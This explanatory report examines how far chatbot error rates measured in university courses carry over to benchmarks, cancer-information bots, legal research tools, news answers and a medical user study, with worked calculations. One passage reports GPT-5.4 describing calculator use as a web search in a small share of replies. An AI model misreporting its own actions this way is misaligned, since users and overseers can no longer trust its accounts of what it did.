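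*AI in the Wild* (Karidi, Amir and Roll, 2026) analysed 15,887 messages from 821 students in six courses at the Technion in Israel. About half the messages were about the task or subject, 30% about an earlier reply from the AI, and 20% about the student's own work. In the three mathematics courses, students mostly asked for explanations and solutions. In courses with open-ended writing, they more often asked the AI to judge or rewrite something. Students chose which conversations to hand in, for up to 2% of course credit. GPT-5 mini classified the messages, and the study did not check its labels against human ones.

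Part of the gap between the 20% at the Technion and the 0.7% at Maryland comes from the definitions, because a message can concern a student's own work without asking for feedback. The tools may also matter, since students may take a draft to a general chatbot and ask the assistant on the course website about the syllabus. An instructor can't safely assume that a chatbot will get the same mix of questions as one at another university, or even as another chatbot used by the same students.

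Other studies disagree about what kind of thinking students' questions require. *How Do I ...?* (2026) classified 6,113 student messages and found that how-to questions were the most common in both practice exercises and graded coursework. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* reports on 574,740 academic conversations with Claude, of which 39.8% involved creating and 30.2% analysing, whereas Karidi and colleagues found that analysis was rare. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the Claude users, far above their share of US students, and most detailed logs also come from computing courses, so much less is known about what students ask in subjects such as history.

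### How benchmark questions are made

Benchmark designers want questions that a program can grade and that current models often get wrong. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had an automated agent write 6,000 questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has one short answer and includes all the context needed. The model gets no documents or search tool, so the benchmark tests what it can recall and whether it abstains when it can't.

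One of the four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), FACTS Grounding, is closer to a course assistant's job. Human contractors chose a document from the web and wrote a request that the model could answer at length from that document. The model receives the whole document, so it doesn't have to find the right passage. The contractors were told to avoid requests that need expert knowledge, mathematics or logical reasoning, which excludes much of what students ask about homework.

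*MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real conversation. Human annotators at IBM wrote conversations, averaging eight turns, about collections of documents. Some of the questions are ambiguous, some can't be answered from the documents, and some make sense only after the earlier turns. Each of the 666 tasks gives the model a conversation up to one question, which it has to answer.

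| | AA-Omniscience | FACTS Grounding | MTRAG-UN | Course log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the questions? | An automated agent | Human contractors | Human annotators | Students who need the answers |
| Is there one clear answer? | Yes | No, the reply is long | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Does the model get the right passage? | No, it gets no documents | Yes, in a full document | In one of two tests | Only if the search finds it |
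| Are there follow-up questions? | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Scores on these benchmarks are not error rates for a course, and some are hard to interpret even on their own terms. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gave Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so about 12% of its answers were incorrect. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" divides incorrect answers by all replies that were not fully correct:

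$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}=\frac{12}{100-79}\approx 57\%$$

The same results therefore give an error rate of 12% of questions asked and a hallucination rate of about 57%. The lowest hallucination rate among leading models was 4%, for Gemini 4 Carbon. A model can get a low rate by declining to answer whenever it isn't sure, so Gemini 4 Carbon didn't necessarily answer 96% of the questions correctly.

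The best FACTS Grounding score in December 2025 was 74.2%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. A reply fails if it contains one unsupported claim or doesn't deal with the request. Two language models judge the replies, and Cheng and colleagues compared their judgments with human ratings of 320 replies. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5 passed 73% of the replies that people considered supported, and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 83%. The score averages the two judges' results. If they judged new replies the same way, a model that never made an unsupported claim would score only about 78%, so Gemini 3 Pro's score doesn't show that 31% of its replies were bad.

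In MTRAG-UN, the best open model tested, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.76 out of 1 for answer quality when it was given relevant passages, but 0.65 when a search program had to find them. Conversations can be hard for stronger models too. *HalluHard* (2026) contains 950 opening questions for conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded, hallucinated in about 30% of cases even with web search.

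Benchmark error rates are high partly because designers throw away easy questions. Cheng and colleagues built another of their tests, FACTS Parametric, from questions that reflect what users want to know, but kept only those that five open models all got wrong. When choosing between questions based on the same source, *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) also favoured those that three leading models had failed.

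In an invented example, a model answers 900 ordinary questions with a 1% error rate and 100 obscure ones with a 40% error rate, so 4.9% of its answers are wrong. If a filter keeps only 18 of the ordinary questions and 80 of the obscure ones, the same model gets about 33% of the remaining questions wrong. Instructors don't filter their students' questions this way, so easy ones, such as what a median is, stay in the log.

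### What could move the error rate

Some differences between students and benchmark users raise the error rate and others lower it, and researchers have measured only some of these differences.

| Difference | Likely effect on a course's error rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Designers discard easy benchmark questions | Lower than on the benchmark | The selection is documented, but the size of the effect in a course is conjecture |
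| Students leave out context | Higher | Measured for search on a benchmark |
| Questions contain false assumptions | Higher | Conjecture for courses |
| Courses have their own conventions | Higher unless the documents explain them | Partly measured |
| Students write in a second language | Higher | Measured outside courses |
| Students work to deadlines | Probably higher | Timing measured, effect on errors conjecture |
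| Students miss errors | Higher in later replies | Low detection measured, effect on later replies conjecture |

Missing context is the best documented of these problems. Nearly half of the MTRAG-UN questions used to test search made no sense without the earlier conversation. For these questions, the best search program put 39% of the relevant passages among its first five results when it used only the latest message. The figure rose to 52% after a language model rewrote the message to include the missing context. Search also did worse on websites where several banks or phone companies had similar pages. A syllabus full of similar assignment notices has the same problem.

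When a question was ambiguous, the models usually assumed a plausible meaning and answered instead of asking what the user meant. A student who types "is it graded?" may get a confident answer about the wrong assignment. At Michigan, though, clear questions got correct answers only slightly more often than unclear ones.

A question can be clear but rest on a false assumption. If a student asks why the late policy takes off 20% a day when it actually takes off 10%, a good assistant has to correct the student before answering. The Budapest audit left such questions out, so it doesn't show how GPT-4 handled them. MTRAG-UN includes a related kind of message, in which the user disputes or doesn't understand the last reply. Models did worse on these than on ordinary follow-ups, but that doesn't show how often they would accept a false premise about a course.

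Benchmark designers also remove local references, which are common in courses. Jackson and colleagues' agent rewrote the question "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" to name the programming language and the operation, so it no longer depended on one source text. A student would more likely ask about "the example on slide 12", and the right answer may depend on notation or a rule that only this instructor uses. GPT-4 did better at Michigan with course materials than without them, but the materials contained more than local conventions, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from those conventions.

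Most evidence about second-language writing comes from general models. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found that three leading models of the time were less accurate and less truthful for users with lower English proficiency. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on 190,911 variants of real requests for writing help. The models didn't copy misspellings into their replies, but the least fluent prompts got noticeably worse replies than the most fluent ones. This result concerns writing quality rather than factual accuracy, so it may not apply to a question about a due date.

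Retrieval seems to make a system more sensitive to how people write. *Out of Style* (2025) found that informal, hard-to-read or ungrammatical questions hurt RAG systems more than models answering without retrieval, because both the search and the generated answers got worse. Using larger models didn't reliably solve the problem. At Mines, 15.5% of the sampled questions contained grammatical errors, a category that included typing mistakes and pasted code without a coherent question. Many of these students may have been native speakers in a hurry, so the figure doesn't measure second-language writing.

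FACTS Parametric includes only facts that don't change or that the question ties to a date, whereas an instructor can move a deadline overnight. In the Mines logs, students ask more questions before exams and late in the evening, when staff are less likely to be around to correct a reply. Hurried students may also write worse questions, but that is conjecture. To be safe, an audit should sample the week before an exam as well as quiet weeks.

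An error that a student doesn't notice can affect the assistant's next reply. If the assistant gives a wrong formula and the student asks it to apply "that formula" to a new problem, the second answer will probably be wrong too. Students at the Technion referred to earlier AI output in about 30% of messages, so errors have many opportunities to carry over. Students who know the field may catch them sooner, but they may also ask harder questions, as the experienced students in Denmark perhaps did.

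### Adjusting for the question mix

An instructor can correct for one difference, the shares of different kinds of question, if graders have recorded an error rate for each kind. Let $w_k$ be the share of questions of kind *k* in the new course and $e_k$ the assistant's error rate on them. The expected error rate per question asked is

$$E=\sum_k w_k e_k$$

In this invented example, the same assistant serves two courses:

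| Kind of question | Error rate | Share in course 1 | Share in course 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 2% | 50% | 20% |
| Concepts | 6% | 30% | 30% |
| Debugging | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| **All questions** | | **6.8%** | **12.2%** |

For course 1, the sum is 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.2 × 20% = 6.8%. For course 2, it is 0.2 × 2% + 0.3 × 6% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.2%. The overall error rate nearly doubles even though the assistant's error rate on each kind of question is the same in both courses.

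The mix of questions can reverse a comparison between assistants. A second assistant with error rates of 3%, 8% and 24% is worse than the first on every kind of question, but its overall rate in course 1 would be 8.7%, lower than the first assistant's 12.2% in course 2. Someone who compared those two overall rates would choose the worse assistant.

Real assistants may not find logistics easy. In the Wisconsin test, GPT-4 got 4 of 21 logistics questions wrong and only 1 of the other 70. Logistics made up 23% of that test, and the overall error rate was 5.5%. If half of the questions had been about logistics, the same rates would give

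$$0.5\times\frac{4}{21}+0.5\times\frac{1}{70}\approx 10.2\%$$

The adjustment assumes the assistant's error rate on each kind of question is the same in both courses. This is a strong assumption, because a category such as "debugging" can contain very different problems. At Michigan, for example, accuracy varied widely between projects. If course 2 has harder programs and the debugging error rate there is 35% instead of 20%, the overall error rate is 19.7%, and the adjustment misses most of the increase. Differences in the documents, the students' writing or the amount of missing context can cause the same problem.

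Both courses also have to sort questions into the same categories in the same way. The moderate agreement among the StudyChat annotators shows how difficult that is. If one team files a question about an error message under "concepts" and the other under "debugging", the shares and the error rates no longer cover the same kinds of questions. The graders also have to use the same definition of a wrong answer. The new course's mix has to come from students using a similar assistant, since what students ask depends on the tool.

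Even when these assumptions hold, the adjusted rate is less certain if the new course asks more of the questions on which errors are common. With $n_k$ graded answers of each kind, treated as independent, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\,\frac{e_k(1-e_k)}{n_k}}$$

If the graders check 100 answers of each kind, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points for course 1 and 4.2 for course 2. An instructor who knows that debugging questions will be the most common could instead grade 30 answers about logistics, 70 about concepts and 200 about debugging. This keeps the total at 300 and reduces the margin for course 2 to about 3.4 points.

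## Whether classroom error rates carry over to other AI systems

Adjusting for differences in the questions asked is hard even when comparing two courses. A cancer-information service or a legal research tool also differs in its documents, its users and often its definition of an error. Measured error rates for such assistants range from 0% to nearly 50%, and much of that variation comes from differences in how researchers counted errors.

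### Cancer questions in Japan

Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, changed the documents while keeping the questions the same. They built six chatbots by combining GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with three sources: the public information website of Japan's National Cancer Center, Google search results, or nothing beyond the model's training. Each chatbot got 62 questions in Japanese, 31 covered by the Center's website and 31 that the researchers wrote from posts on a public question board.

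A reply counted as a hallucination if it contained invented names, wrong information or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm. One researcher graded the replies and asked a physician about the unclear ones.

| Source and model | Questions answered, of 62 | Hallucinations | Rate per question asked | Rate per question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Center website, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
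| Cancer Center website, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 3% | 7% |
| Google results, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 13% | 27% |
| Google results, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 23% | 28% |
| No documents, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% | 37% |
| No documents, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% | 40% |

The 6% hallucination rate in the abstract for GPT-4 with Google covers only the questions that the Center's website could answer. On the other 31 questions, this chatbot gave 16 answers and hallucinated in 6 of them (38%). GPT-4 without any documents hallucinated in 35% of its answers, so the web search reduced hallucinations on those questions only because the chatbot refused more often. The search didn't help GPT-3.5, which hallucinated in half of its 22 answers.

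The Center's website is the closest of the three sources to a set of course documents, because professionals wrote and checked it. GPT-4 refused 9 of the 31 questions that the website answers and made no errors on the other 22, though that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. GPT-3.5 refused only one but hallucinated twice. An instructor who tells an assistant to stick to the syllabus faces the same trade-off between refusals and errors.

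These models are old, but the effect of the documents is hard to dismiss. GPT-4's hallucination rate rose from zero to 27% of answers when it switched to searching the open web. A low error rate in a course with forty checked files is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot that searches the internet will be wrong.

### Legal research tools

The best-known test of commercial RAG systems dates from spring 2024, when Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions to three legal research tools and graded the replies by hand. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%.

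Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have about the same hallucination rate across all replies, but 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's replies were incomplete (refusals, irrelevant answers or answers without citations), compared with 18% for Lexis+ AI and 25% for Westlaw. Excluding incomplete replies, the hallucination rates are about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 45% for Ask Practical Law AI and 44% for Westlaw.

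Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a newer test, used data from July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the replies without knowing their source. On the questions the products answered, three specialist legal tools scored 78–81% for accuracy and ChatGPT scored 80%.

The graders could give partial credit, so these scores don't mean that the tools were wrong about a fifth of the time. A tool could score 80% by earning no marks on one answer in five and full marks on the rest, or by losing a fifth of the marks on every answer. The sample of products is also selective. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and those that had signed up for legal research in an earlier round chose not to take part in this one.

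Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and about a civil code in French. Software split each answer into factual claims and checked whether the evidence supported them. The best system overall combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. On the GDPR questions, 1.5% of its claims lacked support, but 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

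Both figures are right. Its answers made 17.9 claims on average, and if each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of lacking support, the share of answers with at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.015)^{17.9}\approx 24\%$$

Developers and critics can choose between the 1.5% and 20.1% figures to suit their case. Longer answers widen the gap between the two. Westlaw's tool, which did worst in 2024, also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

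Das and colleagues also publish a stricter count of only the claims that contradict the evidence. This count should never be higher than the broader one, but for the same GPT-5 system on the French code it is 16.6% of answers, twice the broader count's 8.3%. The two counts probably compare the claims with different texts, so it would be unwise to rely on small differences between them.

### News answers and OpenAI's own traffic

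The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC. In that audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They asked common news questions, such as whether Trump can run for a third term. Journalists graded about 3,000 replies without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025).

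The EBU found major accuracy issues in 20% of replies, including invented details and outdated information. In the full BBC/EBU report, 45% of replies had a significant issue of some kind. The most common was bad sourcing, such as attributing a claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Including minor problems raises the share to 81%, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its replies, mostly because of its sourcing. A course assistant with a few dozen files has far fewer sources to confuse.

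OpenAI can measure its models on far more conversations than any university can. Williams and colleagues' figure for GPT-5.4 presenting calculator use as a web search is 0.035% of replies, hundreds of times lower than Michigan's 20%. But that figure covers one narrow kind of deception, and the replies come from every sort of chat, including many with no factual question, so it can't be used to infer how often GPT-5.4 gets a fact wrong.

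| Setting | Assistant | What counted as an error | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web programming course, Michigan | GPT-4 with course materials | Incorrect reply | Questions asked | 20% |
| Cancer questions, Japan | GPT-4 with Google results | Invented, wrong or potentially harmful claim | Questions asked | 13% |
| US law, 2024 | Lexis+ AI | False statement or false claim of support | Questions asked | 17% |
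| US law, 2025 | Three legal tools and ChatGPT | Marks lost for accuracy | Questions answered | 19–22% of marks |
| GDPR, 2026 | GPT-5 with keyword search | Claim without support | Claims | 1.5% |
| GDPR, 2026 | GPT-5 with keyword search | At least one claim without support | Answers | 20.1% |
| News, 2025 | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Major accuracy issue | Replies | 20% |
| ChatGPT traffic, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Calculator use presented as a search | Replies | 0.035% |

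Several rows show rates near 20%, but this is a coincidence, because the studies count errors differently. The news audit counts a true statement attributed to the wrong broadcaster as a sourcing issue, while the Michigan study would mark it correct. A long legal answer with one unsupported detail fails the GDPR test, but would lose only some of its marks in the 2025 test of US law. The questions also differ in difficulty. Magesh and colleagues included 70 about recent changes in the law or differences between courts, and 22 that rest on a false premise. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of legal AI, finds that results are hard to compare even within law, because each study tests particular tools on a particular task at one point in time.

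### What changes when people ask the questions

In most of these tests, the questions were not typed by patients, clients or news readers. A large medical experiment shows how much that can matter. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or whatever they would normally use at home.

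When the models got the full scenario and the task directly, they named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that these participants had. The groups were about equal at choosing what to do next, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

For an error rate, the conversations matter more than the participants' final answers.

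| Model | No relevant condition named, model alone | No relevant condition mentioned in the chat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.3% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3 | 0.8% | 33.0% |
| Command R+ | 9.2% | 26.8% |

The models' failure rates rose sharply once people described the symptoms. Command R+, the worst of the three models when tested alone, became the best in the conversations, though the differences between the models there are small enough to be chance. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked the models directly for conditions, while participants could ask whatever they liked. But in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person supplied more symptoms later.

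The rest of the loss came from the participants. Chats mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two people who gave nearly identical descriptions of a bleed around the brain got opposite advice, with one told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. The models' scores on medical exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. They also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

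The experiment used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions. Missing information is also probably less of a problem for course assistants, because a student asking for a deadline has less to leave out than a patient with a headache. The forum posts in the Michigan test already had the gaps that real students leave. Still, an error rate measured on tidy questions from the instructor is probably too low.

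A trial with law students had a more reassuring result. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, 127 students each did two legal tasks with Vincent AI, which uses RAG, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two without AI, in a randomised arrangement (Michigan Law Quadrangle, 2025). They produced about as many hallucinations with Vincent AI as without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones (AI World, *Legal AI past the productivity question*, 2026).

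Students without AI had no chatbot replies to grade, so this count must refer to the finished work. It therefore reflects any checking the students did and can't be compared with the 17–33% of faulty replies in the 2024 test. Users who check a tool's replies can produce sound work even if it makes many mistakes, and some of Bean's participants made bad decisions although the tool had the right answer.

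The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to build this difference into its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Program Companion Document* defines three levels of testing. Model testing checks whether an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, people try to make it fail. Field testing looks at its good and bad effects in regular use. Course evaluations fit this scheme quite well. A fixed question set is model testing, a question about a statistical test that doesn't exist is red teaming, and a log audit is a form of field testing.

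*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications for three scenarios, called TV Spoilers, Meal Planner and Pathfinder. Annotators labelled the conversations and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST's conclusion, which is mainly about method, is that the pilot's three kinds of testing can be combined to assess an application's performance and its effects. NIST is still working out how to carry measurement uncertainty through to the final scores, and anyone comparing two applications would need to know that uncertainty. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for evaluations of this kind.

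### The case for a classroom

Outside education, evaluators rarely have both questions from real users and agreed answers to them. Nishisako and colleagues had reliable answers for half of their questions, but the questions didn't come from patients. OpenAI has real users but no expert who can say what each of them should have been told. In a course, the people who set the deadlines can grade the answers about them. Instructors may still disagree, as the German instructors' low kappas showed, but agreement is no easier to reach in law. Vals AI concedes that a legal research question doesn't always have one fully correct answer, and Magesh and colleagues' graders gave the same verdict on 85.4% of a sample of replies.

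Instructors also know the documents a course chatbot draws on, so a course team that saves the retrieved passages can tell whether an error came from the documents or from the model. Nishisako and colleagues didn't check the web pages that Google returned, so they can't tell how many hallucinations came from the model and how many from bad websites.

Courses also repeat each year with nearly the same syllabus, so a team can replace the search program and leave everything else alone. The BBC could only repeat its audit, because the companies controlled what changed in the meantime. On questions about BBC news, the share of replies with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% in about eight months.

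Finally, students who ask about tomorrow's exam have a real stake in the answer, whereas Bean's participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness. The researchers acknowledge that written scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of real symptoms.

### Four objections and their best replies

Course collections are small and clean. The AI Tutor at Deakin had 38 files, and the Japanese results suggest that leaving such a collection for the open web can change the error rate greatly. The best way to address this limit is to make the collection worse on purpose. A team could add the syllabi of the past five years, then those of similar courses, then web search, and measure the error rate after each addition. This wouldn't give the rate for a law firm's millions of documents, but it would show how quickly accuracy falls as near-duplicates accumulate. A course is a fair model for assistants outside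 universities that also work from a few dozen files, such as one that answers from a staff handbook.

Nearly every published classroom error rate comes from old or cheap models, but a university can rerun the same questions on a 2026 model and grade the new replies. The new rate may not be lower. When Das and colleagues paired the models with a neural search program instead of keyword search, GPT-5 gave answers with unsupported claims more often than GPT-4 did on both sets of laws, partly because it made more claims per answer.

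Teachers often grade tools they built themselves. Outside graders can fix this conflict of interest, as the blinded graders at the University of Pennsylvania partly did. Similar conflicts occur outside education. In the study by Nishisako and colleagues, the consulting physician works for the institution that runs the website the best chatbot drew on, and Vals AI has a customer relationship with at least one of the companies it tested.

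The last objection is that many course assistants give hints instead of answers. If each factual claim independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a hint with one claim contains an error 1% of the time and a full solution with ten claims 9.6% of the time. Counting errors per claim removes only some of this difference, because the claims in a hint tend to be easier to get right. A better solution is to turn off hints for a random half of the questions, if the instructor is willing, or to grade only questions about course rules and concepts, which the assistant answers directly.

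The objection about graders is the easiest to overcome, and the one about small collections is the hardest, because even careful grading of answers drawn from 38 files can't show how often a system that searches the internet would be wrong.

### What could carry over

The kinds of failure are the most likely to carry over. The news audit found outdated information, Lexis+ AI relied on an overturned ruling, and course assistants repeat old deadlines. The cancer chatbots refused questions that their documents could answer, as Jill Watson sometimes does. Citations that don't support the claim turn up across these systems. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for something it doesn't support.

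Demir also tested what models do when the right source is missing, which happens with a course chatbot whenever its search fails. He gave ten models passages from US court opinions and asked which of several listed holdings (the rulings a case stands for) the court had cited. In 1,670 of 5,314 items, he replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct choice was "none of these". Six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding in those items at rates from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a small 2026 model, to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, the model in Dublin's course assistant.

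A more cautious type of model, which returns probabilities instead of text, reduced this to 30%. But it also chose "none of these" for 26% of the items that did have a right answer, while the ordinary models did so for fewer than 8%. The trade-off between errors and refusals looks similar to the one in Japan.

This test also shows why a failure can carry over when its rate doesn't. If the right passage is missing for a share *q* of questions, and the model then gives a wrong answer with probability *w*, missing passages add

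$$q\times w$$

to the error rate per question asked. Suppose *w* is 0.38. A course assistant whose search fails on 5% of questions gets 1.9% of all questions wrong for this reason, and a legal tool whose search fails on 30% gets 11.4% wrong. The model behaves identically in both. In practice *w* will vary too, since a wrong deadline may be more or less tempting than a wrong holding.

Differences between designs may carry over if they are large and have an obvious cause. Adding relevant documents helped at Michigan, in Japan and in the 2024 legal test, but the benefit varied widely. By 2025, ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist legal tools.

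Small differences between systems are much less dependable. Das and colleagues retested six systems on 142 new questions about the same laws, written independently by a legal expert. The share of answers with unsupported claims changed by about 11 percentage points on average, when chance would account for about 5. Llama 3.1, a small open model, stayed well behind GPT-4 in nearly every comparison. But with the keyword search, for both sets of laws, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4 on the original questions and worse on the new ones. On the French code, GPT-5's rate rose from 8.3% to 33.8%. Das and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent, but only the larger gaps were. Since a rate can quadruple when only the questions change, a course chatbot's error rate can't be expected to hold for a hospital chatbot.

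User behaviour probably carries over in part. Students and members of the public both leave out context and often fail to notice mistakes. How often they miss mistakes depends on what they know and whether they expect to check. The law students who used Vincent AI seem to have kept most errors out of their work, while the statistics learners reported only 15% of their chatbot's errors.

Researchers could test whether classroom error rates carry over by running the same two assistants in several courses and in at least one other setting, such as a hospital's information line. They would use one definition of an error throughout, and graders wouldn't know which assistant wrote each answer. Before looking at the results from the other setting, the researchers would publish a prediction based on the course results.

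The prediction must specify a scale, because "the same difference" can mean several things. Suppose assistant A is wrong 6% of the time in the courses and assistant B 12%, and A is wrong 15% of the time in the hospital.

| What stays the same | Predicted error rate for B in the hospital |
|---|---|
| The difference, 6 points | 21% |
| The odds ratio, about 2.1 | 27% |
| The ratio, 2 | 30% |

Telling these predictions apart would take thousands of graded answers. Fewer would be enough to check whether B is worse than A in the hospital at all, and whether the course results predicted the hospital results better than a fixed question set did. Bean and colleagues ran a similar check on exam questions and simulated patients, and both failed it. Nobody has yet tested classroom error rates this way.
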